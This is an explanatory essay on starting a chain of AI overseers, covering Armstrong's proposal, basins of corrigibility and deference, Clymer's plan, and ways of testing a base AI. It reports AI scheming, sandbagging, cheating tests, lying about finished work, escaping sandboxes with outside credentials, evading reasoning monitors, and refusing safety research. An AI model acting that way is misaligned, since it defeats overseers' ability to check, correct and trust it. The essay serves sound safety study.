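# Starting a chain of AI overseers when no AI is trustworthy enough to be its first link

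## What a chain of AI overseers is and why its first link matters

A chain of AI overseers is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to judge unaided. People start with a *base AI*, which they must be able to judge for themselves because they have no trusted AI to help them. The base AI checks, trains or builds a somewhat more capable AI, which does the same for the next, and so on up to a system far beyond human understanding. An *overseer* is the person or AI that judges another AI's work or fitness at a given point in the chain. A *link* is the step from one AI to the next more capable one.

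Here, a *trustworthy* overseer is one that is willing and able to do the job as its principals (the people it works for) intend, even where they cannot check. An honest AI that misses half the faults in its successor is not trustworthy, and neither is an AI that finds every fault but reports only some. The most worrying possibility is *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well to gain trust or power that it will later use against its overseers' wishes. A scheming AI may look exactly like an honest one for as long as people are watching.

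### Why people may need help with judging

Training an AI requires feedback on how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that feedback can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for labelling images or driving. Neither can provide it for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because no single person can take in enough of the situation to tell whether the AI did well. People could judge an economic policy by waiting to see how the economy grows, but then the AI would get feedback only once every few years.

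In practice developers fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. This proxy works until an AI pursues it hard, when the AI may start manipulating users into giving high ratings. A weak judge therefore does more damage than its occasional errors would suggest, because training pushes the AI towards whatever the judge fails to notice.

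Fortunately, judging is often easier than doing. Many people who cannot cook can tell when soup is bad. One of the two assumptions behind the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Every chain needs a similar assumption because the overseer at each link is less capable than the AI it oversees. The size of that difference is the *capability gap*. If judging took as much capability as doing, an overseer could not handle any capability gap.

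Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for tasks with very simple outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because anyone able to tell that "yes" is correct could have answered the question in the first place. Whether the next AI in a chain is trustworthy is a yes-or-no question. They propose asking for an explanation along with the answer, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. In a chain, each overseer would therefore have to pass down its reasons along with its approval, because a bare approval gives the level below almost nothing to check.

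### Armstrong's proposal

The idea goes back to Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God*, a 2007 paper that he circulated on a mailing list in March 2008 with a request for criticism. He assumed that self-improving AI is possible and that it will become far more advanced than people can imagine, though with a basic understanding of humans and their language. He argued that giving such an AI a single wish to fulfil would not make it safe, and neither would giving it the more elaborate goal of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

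Armstrong admitted that limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI sounds ridiculous. He proposed putting a chain of "gradually lesser intelligences" between the top AI and people, and having the chain check the top AI's trustworthiness at each step. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, restates the reasoning from the bottom up. People cannot verify a superintelligence, but they could verify an AI slightly above their own level, which could verify one somewhat above its own level, and so on.

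In this scheme, the top AI works out what would probably follow from adopting a particular moral system, and humans decide whether they find the result acceptable. Armstrong thought this suited human talents, because people are clueless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but skilled at judging those consequences once they see them. Leike and colleagues relied on a similar assumption a decade later. People's judgment can only be as good as the account of consequences they receive, and they can't check that account themselves. The chain is meant to check it for them. If the top AI leaves out something dreadful, one of the AIs in between has to catch it.

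Armstrong acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach. According to the Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, he thought each AI could improve only a limited amount on its creator, because the creator has to understand it. Supervision at every level would slow development, and a chain that failed would have to start again from an AI simple enough for people to comprehend. He also wrote rules for when to restart. The chain would learn only from the values people hold now, so he thought it unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, but he was content with a "suitably great" outcome that did not kill anyone. He also called the procedure political, since the result would depend on what people decided along the way and how they decided it.

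In the abstract of a talk he gave at Oxford, Armstrong described the benefit he hoped for in return. He claimed that an incremental approach reduces "the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust". Friendliness, as the term was used then, meant getting a smarter-than-human AI to bring about a good future for humanity. Trust is a weaker requirement because a base AI does not need to know what a good future looks like if it can inspect the next AI competently and report honestly on what it finds.

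Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that a chain seems to replace the problem of building one safe AI with a version involving many systems, which may be harder. Communication along the chain could break down, or an AI could misjudge the smarter mind above it, both of which Armstrong had admitted. They added that creating "a trusted bottom for the chain" is not necessarily easier than creating a trustworthy superintelligence.

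That last claim looks too pessimistic if it means that the two tasks are equally hard. People can question an AI near their own level, test it on problems whose answers they know, and follow much of its reasoning, and they can do little of this with a superintelligence. But Sotala and Yampolskiy only wrote "not necessarily", and this cautious version is hard to dismiss, because the base AI has to be trustworthy in situations that people cannot check, and these tests don't cover those.

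### The base case and the step

A chain has the logical form of a proof by induction, the method by which mathematicians show that something holds for every member of a series. They prove that it holds for the first member (the base case). Then they prove that whenever it holds for one member, it holds for the next (the step). Call the base AI A₀ and its successors A₁, A₂ and so on. The argument for a chain then runs:

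- Base case: A₀ is trustworthy.
- Step: for every k, if Aₖ is trustworthy, then Aₖ₊₁ is trustworthy.
- Conclusion: every AI in the chain is trustworthy.

It is tempting to put all the effort into the step, since that is where the clever techniques go. But suppose that someone perfects it. Take a chain of three links, which has four AIs, and assume that a trustworthy AI never once approves or builds an untrustworthy successor. Each of the four AIs either is or is not trustworthy, which makes sixteen combinations. The perfect step rules out every combination in which an untrustworthy AI follows a trustworthy one. Five combinations survive:

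| A₀ trustworthy? | A₁ trustworthy? | A₂ trustworthy? | A₃ trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

If A₀ is trustworthy, only the first row remains possible, and people can rely on A₃. Otherwise, the other four rows remain possible, and the perfect step gives no reason to prefer any of them. The step is still perfect in the last row, but only because the chain never contained a trustworthy AI that could have approved a bad successor.

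As an example of the last row, suppose A₀ reviews software and deliberately ignores one kind of hidden back door. It trains A₁ to ignore the same kind, A₁ trains A₂ to do so, and A₂ trains A₃. Each AI examines and approves its successor. The people at the bottom receive three approvals, just as they would in the first row.

The same point holds for degrees of confidence. If the step is perfect and people are 70% sure that A₀ is trustworthy, they can be at least 70% sure that A₃ is. They can be more confident than that only if they have some reason to think that an untrustworthy A₀ would still produce trustworthy successors. Adding more links doesn't raise the figure, however good the links are.

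The comparison with mathematics makes the step from one link to the next look more secure than it is. A mathematician proves the step once for every k, but a developer who has watched a weak AI oversee a slightly stronger one has evidence about those two AIs and perhaps a few like them. Whether the same method works for much stronger AIs is a separate question at each link.

### Overseers that stay and overseers that hand over

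Writers use the word "chain" for two arrangements that work quite differently, and successive versions of LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Chaining* describe both. In one version, each AI stays at its current level after producing its successor so that it can still communicate with those below it. This is a *standing chain*, in which every overseer stays in place and watches the next. Another version starts with a seed AI, which is simple enough for people to understand and goes on to improve itself. Each AI makes an improved copy, understands what it has made, and leaves the next improvement to the copy. If the builder's job ends there and its successor takes over, the result is a *hand-over chain*.

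A standing chain is slow to act because the top needs consent from the bottom before it may do anything, an inefficiency mentioned on LessWrong. But people can keep asking questions for as long as the chain runs. The base AI also stays in place that whole time, and everything people hear about the higher AIs reaches them through it, so an untrustworthy base AI can mislead them about any decision at any time.

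In a hand-over chain, the base AI's only job is to build its successor. Later AIs may inherit whatever the base AI builds into that successor, so the chain may be less safe than this limited role suggests. By the time anyone notices a problem, people may be facing an AI far more capable than they are, with only a record of past approvals to go on.

The forum post *Bootstrapped Alignment* proposes a short chain of this second kind. Developers would first train a "weakly" aligned AI, one that roughly does what people want and lacks the power to cause a catastrophe. They would then use it to build an AI that is aligned by design. According to the post, building the second AI directly would be much better, but nobody knows how, and somebody else may build a dangerous one first. The post also warns that the weakly aligned AI, which is the chain's base case, might turn out more capable than its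 makers intended, and that they probably would not notice. They would then have judged it by a standard suited to a weaker AI.

### Later relatives

Armstrong wrote before anyone had a practical way to train such a sequence. Three later research programmes have a similar structure, and each handles the first link differently.

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for several copies of an AI, the AI learns to reproduce the combined answers, and the person repeats the process with the improved AI. Christiano and colleagues note that the AI begins by answering at random, so in the early stages it learns from the person alone. The base case therefore depends on the person and on how faithfully the AI learns to do what the person does. In their experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network,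 the AI learned almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, and they say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

In *recursive reward modelling*, an AI that people have already trained helps them evaluate the next AI on tasks they could not evaluate alone. Reward modelling itself uses people's feedback to train a model of what they want, and that model then scores the AI during training. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a chain that starts with A₀, which learns from human feedback alone. Each AI after it provides feedback for training its successor.

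A₀ can go wrong even if the people giving feedback are careful. Their feedback may fail to convey what they want, which is a problem of *outer alignment*. Or the AI may come to pursue something other than what the feedback rewarded, possibly while hiding this, which is a problem of *inner alignment*. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling for these two problems, and notes that earlier work had mostly concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. This gap matters for a base AI because a scheming AI is an inner alignment failure.

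Weak-to-strong generalization, studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms its teacher. This suggests that the middle rows of the table, where a poor A₀ has a good successor, could come about by more than luck. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives this idea some mathematical support. Under certain assumptions, when the models predict quantities, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

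*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also shows how much the student still depends on its teacher. For classification tasks, it derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to do well on new cases and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them, including the mistakes. These results are about error, and a teacher that deliberately mislabels particular cases to make its student get them wrong is a different problem from one that is merely weak.

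Anyone who wants to start a chain therefore has to find out whether any existing AI is fit to be the base AI. If none is, they need a *fallback*, a plan for what to do instead. If one is, they still have to ask whether the AI at the top of the chain would also be trustworthy, because of possible *drift*, a gradual change in goals or judgement from one AI to the next.

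## Deciding how trustworthy the first AI must be

People must decide how trustworthy a base AI needs to be before they can test it. The argument by induction treated trustworthiness as all or nothing, but no existing AI or person is likely to be perfectly trustworthy. Several researchers have therefore argued that the base AI need not be perfect, though they disagree about which qualities it can lack.

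### An imperfect AI that repairs its successors

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Paul Christiano, first author of the amplification paper. It concerns *corrigible* AIs, which let people correct them or switch them off and help people keep that ability. A mostly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults, including any tendency to resist correction, so it and its successors would become more corrigible. The starting points from which this happens are called the *basin of corrigibility*, by analogy with a river basin, where all the rain drains into the same river.

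A small difference in the first AI could determine whether the chain improves or gets worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each successor inherits its builder's flaws. An AI with fewer than ten flaws has good enough judgement to remove three from its successor while adding only one, whereas an AI with more than ten removes one and adds three. If the base AI has nine flaws, its successors have seven, five, three and one, but if it has eleven, they have thirteen, fifteen, seventeen and nineteen. The two base AIs are almost equally good, and a test might easily fail to tell them apart.

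Corrigibility alone wouldn't keep a chain safe, because an AI can accept every correction and still build a dangerous successor if it overlooks something that nobody thought to correct. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a broader "Basin of Good Deference". *Deference* here means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building successors, handling outside dangers and choosing strategy, without people checking their work or decisions. An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are better than it is in all three respects, without a catastrophe along the way.

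To be in the basin, an AI must not be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt takes this to mean that it stays under the direction of a group of people or a human-run institution, and doesn't try to seize power or kill anyone. It must also do good work on tasks whose results nobody can check well. One such task is improving the next AI's alignment, which is open-ended and conceptually confusing. An AI that only wrote convincing reports could look as good at this as one that was making progress.

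The AI also needs good strategic judgement. According to Redwood Research, it has to decide when to make AIs more capable and when to work on safety, with little or no feedback on whether it chose well. Greenblatt doesn't expect ordinary progress in AI to supply enough of this judgement, so each generation has to deliberately cultivate it in the next. People could make up for some weaknesses at first. If an AI were fit for everything except strategy, they could keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI was ready. That lowers the bar for the base AI, but only for a while, because people would soon be too slow to keep up.

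An AI could also fall short for lack of time. Greenblatt compares the effort needed to keep each generation in the basin with the effort needed to make it more capable. The safety work might take almost no effort, or it might take ten times as much as the capability work, and rival developers will not wait for it. An AI that would improve its successors if it had ten years might be outside the basin if it has three months. So whether a base AI is good enough depends partly on how far ahead of their rivals its developers are when they start.

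Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% for AIs that start well and have a modest lead, such as a month. This estimate applies only once people have got the base AI right. Greenblatt mostly sets scheming aside as a problem to solve separately, along with anything else that could make behavioural tests badly misleading. He says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily an AI could get into it and whether it exists. He is fairly confident that something like it does, and worries more that reaching it will be very hard. If there is no basin, people could still defer to AIs on other tasks, but not on making further deference go well, which a chain requires.

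One critic of arguments like these draws a comparison with computer security, where engineers fix holes all the time but new features keep opening others, so the number of holes doesn't reliably fall towards zero. If alignment had a simple core, an AI with that core could pass it on. The critic worries that alignment may instead consist of knowing how to handle thousands of awkward cases. An AI that handles its own cases well may then be little help with the new ones that a more capable successor brings. For example, an AI that has stopped making up facts is a better overseer, but that hardly helps it stop its successor from flattering people.

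There might still be a basin for some flaws but not for others, so watching an AI repair the flaws people know about would not show whether there is a basin for the next ones.

### A safer choice than the people it replaces

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, compares handing a task over to AIs with keeping people in charge of overseeing it, rather than asking how good the base AI must be in absolute terms. Human overseers can leak secrets, poison training data, collude with a misaligned AI or make mistakes. Removing them could therefore make a project safer, provided the AIs meet two conditions.

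The *capability condition* is that the AIs are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task, including research skill, anticipating the effects of their own actions, and suspecting when they have missed something. The *trust condition* is that the AIs are about as safe as they appear to be and will stay at least as safe as people until they finish the task. Clymer expects the trust condition to be harder to verify. Developers can learn a lot about capability just by working alongside the AIs.

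Clymer uses "trustworthy" in a narrower sense than the one introduced earlier. He calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its later behaviour in every way relevant to safety. An openly careless AI could be trustworthy in this sense, because tests would show its carelessness. It would fail his standard only because it was visibly less safe than human staff.

This sets a fairly low bar for the AI's values. Clymer observes that people aren't particularly aligned with the interests of society either. They partly want to do their jobs well and partly want their peers' approval, and an AI with the same mixture of motives might qualify. He also describes ways to rely on unaligned AIs, such as having them watch one another or giving them a share in the benefits of AI, though he would much prefer aligned ones.

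A group of AIs could still be worse than a group of people with similar values if all the AIs fail together. Clymer gives the example of a philosophical idea that spreads through a population of identical copies and changes all their values. A human overseer might have noticed and stepped in. He therefore wants the AIs' failures to be no more correlated with each other than human failures are with AI failures.

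The weakness of a comparative standard is that both options can be terrible. Clymer says he is asking only whether a hand-over is safer than continued human oversight. A developer could satisfy his conditions and still face a large risk of disaster, if human oversight would have been even riskier. The comparison also leaves out not doing the task at all, which may be the safest choice if the task is to build a more capable AI.

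### From three months of work to a thousand years

Clymer illustrated his plan with AIs that simulate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had just criticised the plan. People first make an AI that faithfully does what Yudkowsky would do in three months of work. That AI makes one that does six months of his work, which makes one that does twelve, and so on. After twelve doublings, the latest AI would do 1,024 years of his work, and people would have judged only the three-month simulation themselves.

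To get from three months to six, several copies of the three-month simulation could work together on what a six-month simulation would produce. Clymer bets that ten such copies could also tell whether a six-month simulation was as competent as it should be.

The doublings are meant to keep each change small. AIs can behave unpredictably in situations far from those they trained on, but six months of research isn't very different from three. Clymer thinks that if an AI behaves well while its predecessor is evaluating it, then behaves quite differently when it builds its own successor, the most likely explanation is that it was faking all along. Each AI would then mainly need to find out whether the next one is faking.

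Smaller errors could still arise at each link. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but goes over the edge after a hard one. By this analogy, the AIs would notice and fix small errors but not large ones. This is the basin argument again. Clymer says he doesn't know whether it holds in practice, but that AIs which meet his conditions could investigate it as well as people could.

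One reader gave a counterexample to the idea that only an AI that had been faking good behaviour would change its behaviour sharply. A kind and well-behaved musician put in charge of an economy may make dreadful decisions without ever having faked being nice, because being a nice musician doesn't give someone the skills to run an economy. Similarly, building a successor is a different job from doing research, even if both take three months. Clymer replied that developers would check the AIs' skills separately, and that the AIs would follow instructions and wouldn't need to settle new moral questions. The reader answered that the AIs would still be making almost all the decisions about their successors. That seems right, since no set of instructions covers every choice that goes into building an AI.

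Yudkowsky likened the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until those at the bottom are really running a government. Clymer accepted this description after replacing "controlling" with "creating". He uses "controlling" an AI to mean restricting its options so that it cannot act unsafely.

The three-month simulation can control the six-month one during short pieces of work, but not throughout the much longer job of building a twelve-month simulation, so it has to trust the six-month one with that. The same thing happens at every later link. By the end, the AIs are fully capable of doing something other than what people wanted, so what Clymer calls the control property is lost. He claims that the trust property is kept, meaning people can still rely on the AIs, because at each link a trustworthy AI built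 the next one and checked it for faking.

This puts a great deal of weight on the base AI, because people will have no control to fall back on later. Yudkowsky argued that if it is difficult to get trustworthy work out of an AI that plays someone at his level, the plan fails at its first step. He also doubts that anyone could train such an AI without its becoming dangerous, because he thinks a mind able to simulate him would start to reflect on itself. Clymer conceded that the simulations might turn dangerous by default, and called preventing this the bulk of the problem that people have to solve. (Whether training against signs of scheming removes it or merely hides it is a separate dispute.)

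### Judges who cannot recognise a good argument

Yudkowsky's main objection is that if people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, their feedback can't produce an AI that can. He asks readers to imagine Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, in 2020. It wants an AI to tell it honestly whether its expectation of human-level AI around 2050 rests on groundless thinking and social conformity, but it can train this AI only on its own material. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less of a risk than the foundation thinks, so an AI that learns from those judges will learn to reassure them.

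Other readers thought this was unfair to the foundation's actual forecasts, but the argument works just as well for an imaginary foundation. Yudkowsky grants that people who can verify a solution can often train an AI to find one. He asks what they should do when they can't verify it, and they can't verify the base AI's most important work.

Clymer agrees that training an AI to say what people want to hear would fail. He proposes training it to imitate how people improve their opinions. Developers would check whether the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't scheming, he expects that after reasoning for a long time it would reach roughly the same conclusions that people would have reached with that much time.

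Rewarding an AI for how it reasons is better than rewarding its conclusions. Developers can keep some research results out of its training data and watch how it reasons towards them. A judge with poor opinions about alignment could still see that the AI had ignored a decisive experiment. But the judges in Yudkowsky's contest would judge badly again when the subject was alignment, because they would watch the AI dismiss a worrying argument and conclude that it was being sensible.

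Clymer's argument therefore depends on good habits of reasoning carrying over from questions that people can check to questions that they can't. Another commenter asked him why anyone should expect this. Clymer answered that AIs would probably get much of their ability from easily checked tasks, and that developers would then adjust them on hard-to-check ones. He thought the disagreement was mostly about this adjustment. He is probably right, but developers making the adjustment would again be relying on judgements they can't verify. He doesn't explain how they would notice if it had taught the AI to share their mistakes.

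Another reply pointed out that an AI can be free of scheming and still not try hard on long, confusing tasks that nobody can check. This is close to Greenblatt's requirement. Clymer thought developers could test for it by watching the AI's behaviour. The commenter was also fairly optimistic, but thought this was far from obvious.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Another commenter objected to the step from three months to six. Adding thinkers doesn't speed up some kinds of thinking, because each stage needs the result of the stage before. In those cases, ten three-month simulations running in parallel can't do what one simulation does in six months. They could run one after another, but each would know only what the previous one had managed to write down.

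In principle, the simulations could get round this if each did something trivial, such as imitating a single switch in a computer, because enough of them together could carry out any calculation. But then the simulated researcher's good character would no longer protect anyone, since a computer made of honest researchers can still run a dangerous program. The commenter argues more broadly that combining safe things doesn't generally produce a safe thing.

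A more realistic example comes from an earlier debate about splitting a question among many copies of a person. One copy, far down the hierarchy, ignores its own small question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a persuasive argument attached. The copies above it have to choose which messages to pass on. A very large hierarchy will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that best persuade copies to pass them on, whether or not they are true, even though every copy may be doing its best.

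Wei Dai, who took the other side in that debate, doubted that the failings of human organisations are a good guide here. Economists trace much of the waste in organisations to members who want different things, and copies of one person would presumably want much the same thing. His opponent replied that startups of around 20 people who broadly share a goal still have plenty of trouble coordinating. The case of the persuasive message doesn't depend on who is right, because nobody in it is selfish.

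*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment by an organisation called Ought, in which people took turns on programming problems between September and November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the previous work. The players solved some of the problems, though less efficiently than one person working alone. Ought (2018) described the project, Relay, as exploratory and short-term. The commenter who attacked Clymer's step from three months to six therefore overstated the result when claiming that Ought had already tried roughly this and that "it did not work at all".

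One player recalled being handed a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. Turns went better when an earlier player had set out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser said in the comments on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the groups hadn't found the problems easy, but that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, so they couldn't conclude much about the larger question. Reading ten pages would also take up far less of a three-month turn than of a ten-minute one. The experiment tested whether people could get the work done in pieces, not whether the result would be safe.

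The same organisation later ran an experiment that was closer to oversight. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews, without seeing the review or the other steps. They could expose some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. The organisers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The judges were humans, not AIs, but the result is a reason for caution about any chain in which an overseer sees only a small part of what it approves.

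Clymer replied that he had made his example so concrete to bring out disagreements. He doesn't expect safety to scale efficiently in that way. He expects early AIs to train their successors much as people train AIs now, and later ones to find better methods. This largely answers the point about working side by side, because a successor trained like this doesn't have to be an assembly of its predecessors. But it also removes the reason for thinking that each step is small, because the difference between an AI's goals and those of the AI it trains is much harder to judge than the difference between three months and six.

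The discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* also produced a weaker standard, under which the basic unit of such a scheme only has to be cheap and honest. An honest unit puts all its effort into the question it is given and sends its messages in plain English where the operator can read them. It does what it was told, which is a weaker requirement than being a program that people end up glad they ran.

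Starting with honest units that have narrow jobs is appealing partly because people are doubtful starting points. Another commenter suspected that most humans with enormous power would accidentally destroy themselves, and possibly everyone else. These units don't need such power. But safe units can still form an unsafe whole, and a scheme built from them is fully exposed to this problem because no unit has the job of noticing what the whole is doing.

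### What a base AI needs under each standard

Each row of the table describes an AI that isn't scheming. The rows differ most in how much judgement they require. An honest unit needs almost none, while the Basin of Good Deference requires judgement even where nobody can check it.

| Standard | Values | Competence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin of corrigibility | Lets people correct it and helps them do so | Can make its successor more corrigible | Mostly left to the people who correct it |
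| Basin of Good Deference | Stays under human direction, seeks no power, and tries hard on work that nobody can check | Can improve its successors and handle outside dangers in the time available | Chooses good strategy and reasons well with little or no feedback |
| Clymer's conditions | As safe as it appears, and at least as safe as the people it replaces until the task is finished | Better than those people at everything the task needs | Better than theirs, including about where it might be wrong |
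| Clymer's simulated researcher | The same as the researcher's | Can do three months of the researcher's work and build a six-month successor | Changes its mind as reasonably as the researcher would, and can tell whether its successor is faking |
| Honest unit in a larger scheme | Does what it is told and hides nothing | Can answer one small part of a question | Very little, so the design of the scheme has to make up for it |

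## Testing whether any existing AI meets the standard

People can only infer whether an AI is scheming and whether it does good work where nobody can check. The evidence comes from how it handles problems with known answers, how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved, what it writes while reasoning, and what happens inside it.

### Problems with known answers

The simplest test is to give an AI work that people can mark. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a test of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. These figures give a rough idea of how much an AI might miss when reviewing a successor's code.

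Test scores can't show whether an AI would report everything it found. A model with a perfect score could still keep quiet about one particular back door, as A₀ did in the earlier example. A model could also do badly on purpose so that people underestimate it, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

People also can't grade the work that matters most, such as a plan for aligning the next AI. They have to assume that an AI which does well on the problems they can grade will do well on the rest, and results from impossible coding tasks give some reason to doubt this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The honest response was to admit that the task couldn't be done, and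 a base AI would have to make the same kind of admission if its successor were too complicated for it to assess.

### Behaviour when nobody seems to be watching

Developers also build situations in which misbehaving is easy and seems likely to go unnoticed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusing is more honest than sabotage, but an AI that won't examine its successor can't serve as the first link in a chain of overseers.

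Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an AI can reach. The AI could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. Later models did this far less often.

A scheming AI could pass every test by behaving well whenever it suspected that it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to recognise a test. An AI may mention its suspicion, or the suspicion may show up only in its internal activity.

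Anthropic looks for this awareness in its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Here are the results of both tests for three models:

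| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Some of the newer models' improvement on the sandbox test is probably real, at least in sandboxes like these, and not just a result of the models recognising the test. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, but Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from different tests.

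Awareness wouldn't matter if a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way in its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount the model's good results.

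Researchers can estimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on noticing a test by suppressing the internal signals that go with being tested and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. If the model behaves worse after the change, some of its good behaviour depended on noticing the test. If it behaves the same, that is reassuring as long as the researchers suppressed every relevant signal.

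Misbehaviour can also be too rare for a test to find. Suppose an AI sabotages one task in 10,000, chosen at random. The chance that it sabotages none of 1,800 test scenarios is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,800, or about 84%. Over a million real tasks, it would sabotage about 100. A scheming AI wouldn't choose at random, because it could wait for a situation unlike any test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's safety tests of the model, includes a test of whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely.

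### What the AI writes while it reasons

Many AIs write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the *chain of thought* and use other AIs to monitor it. It can reveal a bad intention before the AI acts, or show that the AI reached a good result for a bad reason. But nothing guarantees that an AI writes down the reasoning that determines what it does.

OpenAI found that this evidence had become less reliable in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without detection. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

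These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so, but not that it tends to without being told. According to the system card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard evaluations also found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in that of earlier models. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it calls weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

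Astra's design may lead to later models whose reasoning is even harder to read. It uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking before it writes. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

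A developer might therefore have to choose between a more capable base AI and one whose reasoning is easier to follow.

### What happens inside the AI

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. For instance, they can train a *probe*, a small program that detects a pattern of activity associated with lying or with being tested. This is the most promising kind of evidence against an AI that is good at pretending to be trustworthy, since the AI doesn't have to reveal anything in its words or actions.

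A probe learns from examples, though, and nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which a leading model schemed of its own accord. Researchers instead use *model organisms*, AIs they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A probe that catches these AIs may still miss one that came to scheme by another route, if that AI's internal activity looks different.

The readings also need interpretation, because a probe may detect nothing either when the signal is absent or when the probe targets the wrong pattern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

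### How honest work can produce a false assurance

People have to make a decision based on all this evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call the basis for that decision an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. The estimate should be *calibrated*, which means that if people rate many AIs 1% likely to be scheming, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming. If the next AI will also do safety research, the assessment has to cover whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the AI after that one.

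Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that is effectively a chain, with Agent 0 as the base AI, Agent 1 as its successor, and so on. The plan would obviously fail if people wrongly trusted Agent 0 and it sabotaged the work. It would also fail if nobody could find a way to align the next agent, but people would at least know that. They set both cases aside and argue that the chain could still fail, because an agent that isn't scheming could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

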